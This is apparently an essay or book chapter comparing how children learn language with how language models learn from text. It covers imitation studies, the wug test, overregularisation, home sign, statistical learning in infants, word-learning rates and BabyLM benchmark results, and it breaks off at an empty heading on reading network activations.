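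In Skinner's account, words prompt other words. The word "red" alone might prompt "green", "blue" or "colour", but for an American "red, white" is most likely to prompt "blue". The more complex the string of words, the more it limits what comes next. Where several responses remain possible, a psychologist can predict them only statistically, from how often people have given each one. Next-token prediction uses regularities of the same kind.

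Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, objected mainly that Skinner's terms lost their meaning outside the laboratory. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner attributes the remark to subtle properties of the painting. If the person instead says that it clashes with the wallpaper, Skinner has to attribute the remark to some other property, which nobody could have identified before hearing it. Skinner also allows that a writer can be reinforced by readers who don't exist yet, but in that case "reinforced by" means little more than "hoping for". Chomsky argued that, taken literally, the claim that children need careful reinforcement to learn language is false.

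He cited imitation as part of his evidence and thought it beyond question that children acquire much of their speech by "casual observation and imitation" of adults and other children. An immigrant's child may become fluent by playing in the street, without rewards, while the parents never master the details despite studying hard. Very young children sometimes imitate a new word well on an early try without being taught it.

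Chomsky did not think imitation was enough, because people constantly produce and understand sentences that are new to them. Practice might explain why a student answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, but not how the same student makes a sensible guess when first asked for the seat of the French government. Chomsky suggested that children generalise and form hypotheses in complex ways, perhaps largely innate, and admitted that nobody knew how. Most of what he said about children at this point was everyday observation, and the experiments he cited on learning without reward were on rats, monkeys and birds. Other researchers had to find out how much children copy and which of their utterances they could not have copied.

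### Some children hardly imitate at all

In *Imitation in Language Development*, Bloom, Hood and Lightbown (1974) recorded six children at about the age when they move from single words to short sentences, and analysed more than 17,000 of their utterances. They counted an utterance as imitation if the child repeated all or part of what someone else had said, without prompting and without adding anything, with no more than five other utterances in between. They counted everything else as spontaneous.

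The children differed enormously:

| Child | Share of different utterances that the child only imitated, across recordings |
|---|---|
| Allison | 4% to 6% |
| Gia | 4% to 14% |
| Eric | 15% to 17% |
| Kathryn | 36%, then 11% |
| Jane | 42%, then 32% |
| Peter | 27% to 42% |

Allison and Gia progressed from single words to an average of almost two morphemes per utterance with very little imitation. (A morpheme is the smallest unit of meaning, so "dogs" has two.) Bloom and colleagues checked whether the children were imitating what they heard after a longer delay. When they allowed a gap of up to ten utterances, twice the original limit, they found only four more imitations in all of Allison's recordings and ten more in 5.6 hours of Gia's.

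A child can therefore begin to combine words without repeating what people say. Two clear cases are enough to show that this happens, but the sample is a poor guide to how common it is. It consisted of six first-born children of white, college-educated parents in New York, including Bloom's own daughter. The two cases also don't show that a child could learn English without hearing it. Allison's words all came from other people, and someone could call it imitation when a child hears a word and uses it days later. But as Bloom and colleagues point out, if everything a child has picked up counts as imitation, the word "imitation" no longer explains how the child picked it up.

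The children who did imitate were selective. Peter copied sentence patterns that were just appearing in his own speech, using words he already knew, while Eric copied new words in patterns he already used. Just after his second birthday, Peter produced 19 different imitated utterances with words such as "this" and "that", and 10 spontaneous ones. Three weeks later, he produced 4 imitated and 29 spontaneous ones. He had apparently learned the pattern and largely stopped copying it. In two hours of an earlier recording, adults said 20 sentences with "it" or "one" as the object just before Peter spoke. He repeated only one of those sentences, though he used such pronouns freely. Bloom and colleagues conclude that children imitate what they already partly understand, and that praise from adults can't explain such a systematic choice.

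Language model training is selective in one of these ways. A token that the model already predicts with near certainty adds almost nothing to the loss, so it hardly changes the weights. But training also uses text far beyond the model's present ability, whereas Peter seems to have passed over speech that was beyond his.

### Words that children cannot have heard

In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), Berko used invented words to test whether children know rules or only individual words. She showed each child a picture of a bird-like creature and called it a "wug", then showed two of them and let the child finish the sentence. Among preschoolers aged four and five, 76% said "wugs", as did 97% of first-graders aged five and a half to seven. The children had never heard the word "wugs", so they could not have been imitating it.

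"Wugs" may be too easy a test. Its plural ending sounds like "z", and English doesn't allow an "s" sound straight after "g", so a child who adds any hissing sound will get it right. After "lun", English allows both sounds, as "hens" and "hence" show, so the child has to know which one makes a plural. Even so, 86% of the children gave the right plural for "lun", and no child chose the "s" sound.

Berko also found that the children could not apply their rules to every new word. When she showed them a glass and then two, 91% said "glasses". When she showed them a "tass", only 36% said "tasses", and most of the rest said "two tass" with complete confidence. The past tense gave a similar result, as 73% said "melted" but only 33% said the invented "motted". The children evidently knew "glasses" and "melted" as individual words, and had a rule that did not yet extend to new words of that shape.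 Their rules also differed from those of adults. Half of the 12 adults she tested gave "bang" or "bung" as the past tense of "bing", like "sang" and "clung", but only one child out of 86 did. The children had worked out a system from what they heard that was not simply a copy of the adult one.

Mistakes in ordinary speech give similar evidence. Children say "goed" and "breaked", and Marcus (1996), in *Why do children say "breaked"?*, argues that they can't be imitating their parents, who almost never say such things. The errors are infrequent, though. Marcus, Pinker and colleagues (1992), in *Overregularization in language acquisition*, analysed 11,521 past-tense uses of irregular verbs by 83 children and found a median error rate of 2.5%, so a typical child said "went" far more often than "goed".

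Marcus explains the errors by memory and a rule. The child stores "broke" as a separate item, and when it doesn't come to mind, the child adds "-ed" instead. This predicts fewer errors on verbs that children hear often, and 18 of the 19 children whose data allowed the comparison showed that tendency. It also predicts that the errors will begin only once the child has learned the rule. A boy called Adam added "-ed" to regular verbs in 8% of the places that needed it before his first such errors, and in 73% during the period when he made them.

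Maratsos (2000), in *More overregularizations after all*, disputes the emphasis on low rates of errors like "goed". He argues that the overall rate would be low for most children even if "goed" were an alternative in their grammar and not a lapse of memory. He also finds substantial periods of such errors in three children, Abe, Adam and Sarah, with much higher rates in Abe. Both sides accept that children say things they have not heard, but they disagree about what happens in the child's mind when the error occurs.

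Neural networks can also make errors like "goed", which complicates using such errors to separate children from machines. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small network on pairs of verbs and their past tenses. It contained no explicit rule, but it made the same kinds of errors as children. Marcus argues that children make them for a different reason. A network of this type adds "-ed" to "grow" because it has learned "glow" and "glowed", but children make no more errors on irregular verbs that resemble many regular ones than on other irregular verbs. German children readily add the plural ending "-s" to nouns that don't take it, even though fewer than one in ten German nouns do.

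These are good reasons to doubt that such a network is an accurate model of a child. But the network was trained only to match correct forms, and it still produced forms that were not in its training data. If "goed" proves that a child does more than imitate, the same error proves that the network does too. The error is evidence of generalisation, which is only one part of competence. It is not by itself evidence of understanding, because the network was given the sounds of verbs but no information about their meanings.

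### Signs invented without a language to copy

Some deaf children with hearing parents grow up with no language they can use, because they can't hear speech well enough to learn it and nobody around them signs. Many of them invent gestures to communicate with their families, and researchers call these gesture systems home sign.

In *Spontaneous sign systems created by deaf children in two cultures* (1998), Susan Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander compared four such children in the United States with four in Taiwan. Both groups strung gestures together into sentences in similar ways. They tended to put the gesture for the thing acted on before the gesture for the action, so a request for help with a jar might run "jar, open". They also combined several ideas in one sentence. Their mothers gestured too, but the mothers' gestures didn't consistently follow these patterns.

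Home sign is the strongest evidence that children contribute some of the organisation of language themselves. The deaf children who developed it may well have taken individual gestures from their parents, and they had people to communicate with and a shared world to communicate about, but they had no language from which to copy the structure.

Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, tested deaf adults in Nicaragua who had no language to learn from others and had used home sign all their lives. They held jobs, handled money and used their fingers to communicate about numbers. Yet they did not reliably represent exact numbers above three, whether they were describing a set of objects or matching one set to another. Hearing children learn to represent larger exact numbers by learning the count list. They often start reciting it before they know what the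 words mean, so copying what others say seems to be a step towards understanding in this case.

### Copying a movement, a result or a goal

So far "imitation" has meant repeating words. In research on actions, it can mean copying a movement, a result or a goal, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a father with muddy hands turns on a tap with his elbow. If his daughter then uses her elbow, she copies his movement. If she uses her hand, she copies the result, running water. Now suppose the tap sticks and the father gives up. If his daughter then gets it running, she copies his goal, since he produced no result for her to copy.

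Andrew Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, showed 18-month-olds failures of this kind. In one, an adult tried to pull apart a dumbbell-shaped toy, but one hand slipped off the end each time. Toddlers who had seen only failed attempts pulled the toy apart about as often as toddlers who had seen the adult succeed, and much more often than those who had seen neither. Far fewer toddlers pulled it apart after watching a mechanical device with pincers make the same slipping movements. Meltzoff concluded that the toddlers saw the person, but not the machine, as trying to do something.

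Chi-Tai Huang, Cecilia Heyes and Tony Charman (2002) repeated the experiment and got the same main result, but doubted the conclusion. They found that toddlers also did well when they saw no failed attempt and the display only drew attention to the relevant parts of the object. The children might have learned what the objects could do without thinking about what the adult wanted. Others object that children might pass the task by recognising desires rather than intentions. *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children with Autism* reports that autistic and typically developing children were equally good at finishing an adult's failed acts. The researchers took this as evidence that the autistic children could work out intentions, but they acknowledged the objection about desires.

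Seeing an adult's goal seems to help infants learn. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn* describes an experiment with 70 infants aged 16 months, in which a toy car rolled out of reach and the infants needed a rake to get it back. Some infants only watched an adult use the rake. For others, the adult first stretched towards the car and said that she couldn't get it. According to *Infants' Understanding and Production of Goal-Directed Actions*, infants were more likely to learn to use the tool after seeing the adult's intention. However, reaching for the car also directs the infant's attention to it, and that alone might explain the difference.

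György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király (2002), in *Rational imitation in preverbal infants*, tested whether infants consider why someone chose a method. Fourteen-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead, either with her hands free or while holding a blanket around herself with both hands. When her hands had been free, 69% of the infants later touched the lamp with their heads, compared with 21% when her hands had been busy. The researchers suggest that infants assume a person with free hands must have a reason for using her head, whereas a person holding a blanket has no choice.

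Norbert Zmyj and colleagues (2009) found a similar difference in 12-month-olds, using an adult whose hands were tied to the table. But researchers dispute the explanation. Markus Paulus and colleagues (2011) pointed out that an adult with free hands rests them on the table as she leans forward, as an infant also has to. Infants may copy that version more because they can match it with their own bodies. Miriam Beisert and colleagues (2012) suspected that the blanket distracted the infants. When they changed how much the surroundings attracted the infants' attention, they got the opposite of what the rational account predicts. The original finding is real, but it is weak evidence that 14-month-olds reason about other people's choices.

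In a study by Malinda Carpenter, Nameera Akhtar and Michael Tomasello (1998), infants aged 14 to 18 months watched an adult do two things to an object, after which something interesting happened. The adult said "There!" after acts meant to look deliberate and "Whoops!" after acts meant to look accidental. The infants copied almost twice as many of the deliberate acts as the accidental ones. *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)* includes a version of this task, in which the adult flaps the lid of a box with a "Whoops!", presses a button with a "There!", and the box opens to show a fish. A child passes by pressing the button and leaving the lid alone. A child could do this without the idea of an accident, by copying whatever came just before the fish or by avoiding anything that makes an adult sound dismayed, though that would still be selective imitation.

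Older children sometimes copy actions that serve no purpose. In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil (2007) showed children aged three to five how to get a toy out of a box, and included plainly useless steps, such as tapping the box with a feather. The children copied these steps even though they had practised spotting silly steps, been praised for it, and been explicitly warned not to copy them. Lyons and colleagues argue that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as causally necessary. Ben Kenward and colleagues (2011) found that the children they questioned said the useless step had to be done but couldn't say what it was for. They think children instead take the step as a rule about how to do the task.

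In an earlier experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005), chimpanzees left out the useless steps once they could see through the box, while children kept copying them. But R. E. W. Berl and Barry Hewlett (2015) found little of this copying among the children of the Aka, a foraging people of the Congo Basin.

These experiments show that young children choose what to copy, and that by about 18 months they can complete an act they have never seen anyone finish. Researchers have not settled how much of this depends on grasping a goal. Children also do not always put the goal first, and many faithfully copy pointless movements at an age when they could easily skip them. Copying a convention exactly can be sensible for someone learning a language, because the only reason to say "dog" rather than some other word is that everyone else does.

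### What the argument from origin can keep

Children imitate, to very different degrees, and they come to understand, so a learner that imitates may still understand. But the argument's premise is about learning only by imitation, and children do more than imitate. They extend endings to new words, give structure to their own signs and ignore much of what they could copy. They are therefore not a direct counterexample to the premise, but they show how much a critic has to establish before calling a learner a mere imitator. The critic has to show, through tests on new material like Berko's, that the learner does nothing beyond reproducing what it was given. It is not enough to show that all its words came from other people, since that is true of any hearing child, or that its training rewarded a close match, since the past-tense network was trained that way and still generalised.

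The sceptic's best reply is that children and models copy different things. A child who sees an adult try to pull a toy apart and fail, because their hand slips, will pull the toy apart. A model in pretraining gets the lowest loss by predicting the text as it was written, including any mistakes. On this view, children imitate what people are trying to do, which is a form of understanding, while models imitate only the output, which doesn't require understanding its purpose.

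For this argument to work, the sceptic first has to show that models fail to pick up goals. Pointing to the loss function would only repeat the redescription fallacy. What people write next often depends on what they want, so a model might predict a letter of complaint better by tracking whether the writer wants a refund or an apology. A fair test would resemble Meltzoff's. The model would read about someone who tries and fails to do something in an unfamiliar situation, where the text never states the aim, and would have to identify what would have counted as success. A model that could only continue with more failed attempts would support the sceptic's case. The outcome might differ between base models and models trained on checkable results.

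The sceptic also has to show that copying goals gives children their understanding, rather than merely accompanying it. The action experiments can't establish this, because they didn't measure the children's understanding of language. Research on how children use a speaker's intentions to learn words is more relevant. Even there, working out goals is nearly part of recovering a speaker's intent, but it is much less obvious that a learner needs it to draw the right inferences from a sentence.

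Finally, including more information about goals in a model's training should make a difference. There is some evidence of this in robots. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gave nine robot-control models a demonstration of a person doing a task, then tested them on the task in scenes that resembled the original less and less. Performance held up when the objects were in new places or looked different, but collapsed when the robot had to reach the same goal with a different kind of object, such as filling a cup from a tap after a demonstration with a teapot. Without extra training, every model succeeded less than 13% of the time on tasks it had not seen before. This is the failure the sceptic describes, though in models that control robot arms rather than language models. But models already trained on the researchers' matched recordings of people and robots improved a great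 deal with only ten more paired demonstrations, so the failure is at least partly due to the training data rather than to imitation itself.

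## What children learn from patterns in speech, and how much speech they need

Before children can copy a word, they have to pick it out of a stream of speech that has no reliable pauses between words. One clue is which syllables tend to follow each other. In "pretty baby", the syllable after "pre" is easier to guess than the one after "ty", because "ty" ends a word and many different words could follow. An infant who kept track of such patterns could find where words begin without knowing what any of them mean.

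### Two minutes of invented speech

Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, tested whether infants do this. They invented four words, "bidaku", "padoti", "golabu" and "tupiro", and played the infants two minutes of synthesised speech in a flat voice with no pauses. The infants heard "bidakupadotigolabubidaku" and so on, at 270 syllables a minute. Each word occurred 45 times, in random order but never twice in a row.

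The only sign of a word boundary was the transitional probability, the chance that syllable Y comes straight after syllable X:

P(Y | X) = frequency of the pair XY ÷ frequency of X

A short stretch of such speech is enough to calculate it:

bi da ku pa do ti go la bu bi da ku tu pi ro pa do ti bi da ku go la bu

"Bi" occurs three times and "da" follows it every time, so P(da | bi) = 3/3 = 1. "Ku" also occurs three times, but "pa", "tu" and "go" each follow it once, so P(pa | ku) = 1/3. In the full recording, the probabilities were also 1 inside words and about a third between them. A language model that had learned only these probabilities would have a loss of 0 bits inside a word and about 1.58 bits at the start of the next one, so a rise in loss would mark the start of a word.

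To find out what the infants had learned, the researchers repeated a three-syllable string over a loudspeaker for as long as the infant kept looking at a blinking light. Infants who know a sound well tend to listen longer to something less familiar. Each experiment tested 24 infants:

| Comparison | Listening time, words | Listening time, other strings |
|---|---|---|
| Words against syllables in an order that never occurred | 7.97 s | 8.85 s |
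| Words against strings that straddle a boundary | 6.77 s | 7.60 s |

The second comparison is harder because strings such as "pigola" had also occurred in the recording, whenever "daropi" was followed by "golatu". The differences are less than a second, but differences this large would occur less than 4% of the time if the infants had learned nothing.

The infants might simply have recognised what they had heard most, since each word occurred 45 times and each boundary-straddling string only about 15 times. In a follow-up, the same researchers used some words more often than others so that the words and straddling strings in the test had been equally frequent, and infants still told them apart.

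*Statistical learning* (Aslin, 2017), a review of the research that followed, reports dozens of confirmations with other senses, kinds of material and species, all without instruction, reward or feedback. Since other species can do this and never learn to talk, statistical learning can't be enough for language. The infants who heard "bidaku" also learned nothing about meaning, because it has none. But the ability does seem to prepare infants to learn meanings. Katharine Graf Estes and colleagues (2007) played 17-month-olds a similar stream of speech and then used parts of it to name objects. The infants learned a name if it had been a word in the stream, but not if it had spanned the boundary between two words.

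Eight-month-olds match patterns in speech. People who call language models pattern-matchers usually mean to contrast them with children, but any contrast has to come from what else children do.

### Matching words to things

A child who has picked out the word "ball" still has to work out what it refers to, and most scenes contain more than one candidate. Linda Smith and Chen Yu (2008) tested whether infants can do this by comparing scenes, which psychologists call cross-situational learning. They showed 12- and 14-month-olds two objects at a time while a voice said two invented words, with nothing to indicate which word went with which object. For example, an infant might hear "bosa" and "manu" while looking at a star and a ring, and later hear "bosa" and "colat" while looking at the star and a cone. The infant can't tell what "bosa" means from either scene alone, but only the star appears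 in both. After 30 such scenes, shown in less than four minutes, the infants looked longer at the right object when they heard its name.

The infants could have learned the words in two ways. They might keep a tally of every object each word has appeared with, so that after two scenes "bosa" has two points for the star and one each for the ring and the cone. Or they might guess one meaning, remember only that, and check it the next time they hear the word. If the guessed object is missing, they drop the guess and make another. John Trueswell and colleagues (2013) called the second method "propose but verify" and tested it on adults, who heard an invented word, saw five pictures and had to choose one. People who had chosen wrongly the last time they heard a word did no better than chance the next time. Someone keeping a tally should have done better, because the right object had been on the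 screen both times.

These were adults, who may learn differently from infants, and five pictures are a lot to keep track of. Daniel Yurovsky and Michael Frank (2015) found that adults remember something about the alternatives when there are fewer. The evidence fits a learner who concentrates on one guess and remembers as much as they can about the others. Pretraining is closer to the tally, since every token changes the weights a little without limiting the model to one meaning.

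Both methods need a scene to go with the words. A base model trained on text alone gets only the words, which is a premise of the argument from form, while a model trained on captioned pictures gets something more like what Smith and Yu's infants had. But even children sometimes get little help from a scene.

### Learning a verb from its sentence

The psychologist Lila Gleitman (1990) argued that children could not learn most verbs just by watching what happens when people use them. Whenever a fox chases a rabbit, the rabbit flees from the fox, so the same scenes accompany "chase" and "flee". Other verbs, such as "think", describe things children can't see. Gleitman proposed that children also use the structure of the sentence, a process called syntactic bootstrapping. If the fox "blicks the rabbit", blicking is probably something one creature does to another. If the fox "blicks that the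 rabbit is late", it is probably a kind of thinking or saying.

In a study by Sylvia Yuan and Cynthia Fisher (2009), two-year-olds watched people use a made-up verb in conversation, without seeing the action it described. The children heard either "Jane blicked the baby!" or "Jane blicked!" Later they saw two videos side by side, one of a person acting alone and one of a person doing something to somebody else, and heard "Find blicking!" Children who had heard "Jane blicked the baby!" looked longer at the two-person video than those who had heard "Jane blicked!" The difference remained when the test took place on another day.

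The children learned something about what a verb means just from hearing it in sentences, which is evidence against the view that the form of a sentence carries no information about the world. But unlike Bender and Koller's octopus, they already knew what a baby was and that people do things to each other, so they only had to choose among ideas they already had.

Infants begin to learn nouns from the words around them before they are two. Brock Ferguson and colleagues (2014) let infants hear sentences such as "The dax is crying" with no dax in sight, then showed them an animate and an inanimate object. At 19 months, infants looked toward the animate one, since only living things cry. At 15 months they did not, perhaps because they knew too few verbs.

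### A name for something hidden

Luchkina and Waxman (2025), in *Semantic priming supports infants’ ability to learn names of unseen objects*, gave younger infants an easier clue. In a video, an actor pointed to an apple, an orange and a banana and named each one. She then turned to look at a fourth object, which her body hid from the infant, and said "Look, a modi!" Afterwards the infant saw two unfamiliar things, a dragon fruit and an ottoman, and heard "Where is the modi?" An infant who thought the modi was something like the other three should look at the dragon fruit.

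The 67 infants aged 15 months were divided among three conditions. In the main condition, they looked at the dragon fruit, or its equivalent in the trials with animals, clothes and vehicles, 68% of the time. In the second, the question used a different new word from the one in the video, and the figure was about 56%, not reliably different from an even split. This suggests that the preference in the main condition did not come simply from having seen other fruit. In the third, the three visible objects had nothing in common, and the infants showed no preference.

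A separate group of 67 infants aged 12 months failed. Few infants that young know words like "banana", so parents read them a picture book of the relevant words every day for a week. The infants then recognised nine of the twelve words but did no better with the modi. Their failure is hard to interpret because they looked more at the fruit, animals, clothes and vehicles in all three conditions. A general preference for these may have hidden a small effect of the new word.

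The success at 15 months is more convincing, although each condition had only 21 to 23 infants. A pilot study of 18 other infants, using laboratory equipment, gave almost the same figure, 68%. After registering their plan, Luchkina and Waxman shortened the period of looking time they analysed, which made the effect larger, but the result was significant either way. They also admit that an unexpected word in the second condition might have disrupted the infants' thoughts of fruit. If so, the infants needn't have formed any idea of the hidden object.

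The infants had more than words to learn from, because the actor had pointed to real objects and named them, and she looked towards the hidden one. But they could not see the object she called "modi" when she named it. A language model trained on text can do the first half of this task, because it soon learns to treat a word that appears in lists with "apple" and "banana" like other names of fruit. To choose the dragon fruit, it would also need some connection between those names and pictures.

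By 15 months, knowing a few words already helps an infant learn the next one. This may be one reason children can learn language from hearing so little speech.

### Why children need fewer words as they get older

The speech a child hears is a tiny fraction of the size of a language model's training text. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that adults say about 1,500 words an hour to an average child. At 12 waking hours a day, that is around 560,000 words a month and 20 million by the age of three. The text stage of training for Xiaomi's smaller MiMo model used 26 trillion tokens, roughly a million times the three-year-old's total. According to BabyLM (2026), the website of a yearly competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, was trained on more than 10,000 words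 for every word a 13-year-old has heard.

This disanalogy holds only if models lack children's ability to learn from little language. Frank's study is the most direct comparison so far.

It starts from an older idea, that each word is a bucket and each hearing of the word adds a drop. When the bucket is full, the child knows the word. Frank asked whether the drops stay the same size. The probability that child i says word j depends on the child's ability θ and the word's difficulty δ:

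P = exp(θᵢ − δⱼ) ÷ (1 + exp(θᵢ − δⱼ))

Ability grows with age t, in months:

θᵢ(t) = ξᵢ + κᵢ log(t ÷ 18) + log H

Here ξ is how efficiently the child learns, H is the number of waking hours in a month, and 18 months is a reference age. The exponent κ (kappa) is the important term because the formula implies that the odds of a child saying a given word rise in proportion to age raised to the power κ. If κ is 1, all speech counts equally, so a child who has heard twice as much has twice the odds. If κ is greater than 1, speech heard later counts more, which Frank calls an accelerating accumulator.

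Suppose a child has a 10% chance of saying "spoon" at 18 months. By 24 months the child has heard a third more speech. With κ = 1, the odds rise by a third and the chance becomes 13%. With κ = 11.5, Frank's estimate for one of the American samples, the odds rise 27-fold and the chance becomes 75%.

The data came from checklists on which parents marked the words their child said. The 1,841 children were aged 8 to 36 months and learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, and each had at least three checklists from different ages. The average exponent in the five samples ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. A version with κ fixed at 1 fitted far worse, and spread the learning of these toddlers' words over ages up to 254 months (21 years). Frank gives the example that a toddler may have heard "book" thousands of times before saying it, whereas a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and use it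 the next day.

For the comparison, Frank trained small language models with the GPT-2 design on up to 24 million words of transcribed conversation with children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. During training, the loss on each word fell along an S-shaped curve, whose steepness gives an exponent comparable to κ. For 609 words from the parents' checklist, the exponents clustered around 1. Because a model, unlike a child, goes through the same text many times, Frank also trained 180 separate models on different amounts of text, from half a million words upwards. Learning didn't accelerate with more text either. Each doubling of the text removed about a fifth of the loss that could still be removed, whether the models started with one million words or twelve million. Fitting the same kind of curve to the children's data still gave exponents far above 1.

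The difference is too large to be an accident of the method, but the two exponents measure slightly different things: whether a child says a word, and how well a model predicts it. Parents reported only what their children said, and as the boys who understood without speaking showed, a child can understand words without saying them. Some of the acceleration may therefore be in learning to talk. Frank also measured the children's progress against their age. A two-year-old has a faster and more capable brain than a one-year-old, while a GPT-2 model has the same network throughout training. No experiment has yet changed one of these factors to see whether the exponent changes.

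Frank considers two main explanations. The first is that children's memory and processing speed improve, so they get more out of each sentence. The second is that they learn how to learn, using the words and grammar they know to work out the rest, as Yuan and Fisher's two-year-olds did. If the second is right, children's efficiency is partly a result of understanding rather than a precondition for it. But Frank cites earlier modelling by Colleen Mitchell and Bob McMurray, who found that letting known words help with new ones changes the timing of vocabulary growth but does not by itself make it accelerate. Changes in the speech children hear are a less likely cause, since adults talk to them at a roughly constant rate over this period and do not closely tailor their language to what each child knows.

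Larger models can also learn a word quickly through in-context learning, which Frank's exponents don't cover. Tom Brown and colleagues (2020) told GPT-3 that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and it wrote a sensible sentence about a little sister doing farduddles. In-context learning doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps no trace of the word after the conversation unless someone stores it elsewhere. Frank points out that such abilities usually appear only after training on far more words than any child hears.

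So models learn less efficiently than children during pretraining, though large ones have a temporary substitute for that efficiency. This gap may not be permanent. Wentao Wang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained small models to use a new word after a few example sentences, with different words each time. Even models that had learned only from a child-sized amount of speech to children became comparable at this to a model pretrained on vastly more text. At least some of the gap therefore comes from the usual way of training rather than from neural networks themselves.

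### People who learn more slowly

The second question is whether people who learn words less efficiently still come to understand them. Children with developmental language disorder typically need to hear a new word more often than their classmates before they learn it. People still accept that these children understand the word once they can use it and follow it in new sentences.

Children also hear very different amounts of speech, from 100,000 to a million words a month according to Frank. The Tsimane, who farm and forage in Bolivia, rarely speak directly to their small children, and some autistic children learn a good deal of language from screens. These children learn at different speeds, but unusual input does not by itself prevent understanding.

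However, no known person has needed a million times the usual amount, so these cases can't show that a learner could be arbitrarily slow and still learn the same things.

### Models trained on as much text as a child hears

BabyLM provides the best evidence on the third question because it removes most of the text that language models usually train on. Entrants in its English divisions may use 10 million or 100 million words, and since 2025 they may make at most ten passes through that text. Frank estimates that a child has heard 10 million words by about 18 months.

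The most common test of grammar, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, compare results from several years:

| Who or what took the test | Words of training text | BLiMP score |
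|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | none | 50% |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual adults | – | about 90% |

GPT-BERT, the best of them, learned partly by predicting the next token and partly by filling in blanks in the middle of a text. Its developers could also train it on the same text as many times as they liked, because the limit on repetition did not yet exist.

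Ten times as much text adds only five points, so these models learn much of their basic grammar from the first 10 million words. But they do badly on rarer constructions, including some that linguists cite as evidence that children have an inborn grasp of grammar. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front. A learner with the simpler rule "move the first one" would say "Is the boy who smiling is happy?", a mistake children almost never make. GPT-2 models trained on 10 million or 50 million words scored hardly above chance on such questions.

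The kind of speech children hear doesn't seem to explain why they need fewer words than language models to learn grammar. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of speech addressed to children got the same score on BLiMP, a grammar test, as models trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia, and the other studies show no consistent pattern. Bazin and colleagues conclude that models and children process their input differently. They also reject some linguists' and philosophers' claim that language models have disproved Chomsky's argument for inborn constraints. They say the models that do well on grammar were trained on far more words than a child hears. Children reach adult-like grammar at about five, after hearing some 50 million words.

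Scarce text limits models' knowledge of the world more than their grammar. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading entries in the 10-million-word division. They scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, a grammar test, but only 36% to 41% on a test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing gives 37.5%. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a paper on a French entry, gives 80.75% as the best English BLiMP score so far among all entries in the 2026 round.

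The 2025 BabyLM Challenge included a version of Berko's wug test, in which models had to choose the past tense of invented verbs. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports no improvement over the first 10 to 50 million words of training. After that, the models' choices grew more like people's. The paper also describes an entrant's study of conversational norms, such as giving a relevant answer, in which models trained on 100 million words were still well behind children.

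Limiting a model's training text to the amount of language a child hears therefore greatly changes what the model can do. Models trained on so little text learn the more common patterns of grammar, but very little about how objects behave and not much about what speakers are trying to do. Toddlers learn in nearly the reverse order, since they know what happens to a tipped cup long before they master the passive voice.

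### Does needing more text mean understanding less?

The small models are poor evidence about the ones people use, which pass tests much harder than any in BabyLM. A critic who counts the data gap against the large models has to explain why it matters how many examples they needed to reach that level.

The factor of a million exaggerates how slowly models learn language, which weakens one argument that they don't understand it. The argument is that understanding makes learning easier, as someone who has grasped how one lock works needs fewer demonstrations of the next, so a learner that needs trillions of words must not understand any of them. But most of a model's training text covers things no three-year-old knows, such as organic chemistry, case law, programming and dozens of other languages. The gap is much smaller for ordinary grammar. Models also start from random weights, while an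 infant starts with a brain shaped by evolution, so some of the child's efficiency may be inherited. The word count also leaves out everything a child sees and touches.

The amount of training text matters more for judging the evidence, because a larger text is more likely to contain a test question or one very like it. Tests on newly invented material, like Berko's, are therefore even more important for models than for children.

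Because a language model needs many examples to learn something, it will probably be worse at subjects people rarely write about, such as a language with few books or the customs of one village. In-context learning can make up for some of this if the user supplies the missing information. Otherwise, a model's good answers about well-documented subjects are poor evidence of how it will do on obscure ones.

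These limits affect how far a model's competence reaches and how easily we can verify it, but they give no reason to deny competence where a model passes tests on new material. The gap in data between models and children therefore mostly concerns how a learner reaches understanding. It has even less to do with reference, because if text can't supply what words are about, as Bender and Koller argue, learning from it as quickly as a child learns from speech wouldn't help.

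## Does predicting text produce more than copies of text?

A model that correctly answers a question found nowhere in its training text has done more than copy, but the answer doesn't show how the model reached it. Researchers can look for the method inside the network. They have learned the most from small models trained on game records and simple programs, because they know exactly what process produced the text and can check whether the network has learned to represent that process.

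### When a lower loss takes more than copying

Suppose the training text contains many sums such as 4738 + 2659 = 7397, and a model predicts each answer one digit at a time from the left. If it gives all ten digits equal probability, its loss on the first one is 3.3 bits. If it adds the leading digits, 4 and 2, it can narrow the choice to 6 or 7, depending on whether the rest of the sum carries over. That happens about half the time, so the loss falls to 1 bit. To remove the last bit, the model has to determine whether 738 and 659 add up to at least 1,000. Memorisation only helps with sums that appear in the training text, which may contain very few of the 81 million sums of two four-digit numbers. For the rest, the model needs some procedure equivalent to addition.

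Training may never teach a model to carry. The shortcut of adding only the leading digits already removed 2.3 of the 3.3 bits, and if long sums are rare in the text, the remaining error hardly affects the average loss.

In chess notation, "Nxd5" means that a knight captures a piece on d5, so the move is possible only if a knight can reach d5 and an enemy piece stands there. A game record lists the moves but not the positions of the pieces. A model can predict opening moves fairly well by remembering which moves usually follow which. Later in the game, nearly every position is new, and the surest way to predict a legal move is to keep track of where the pieces are.

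### Reading a network's activations, and changing them

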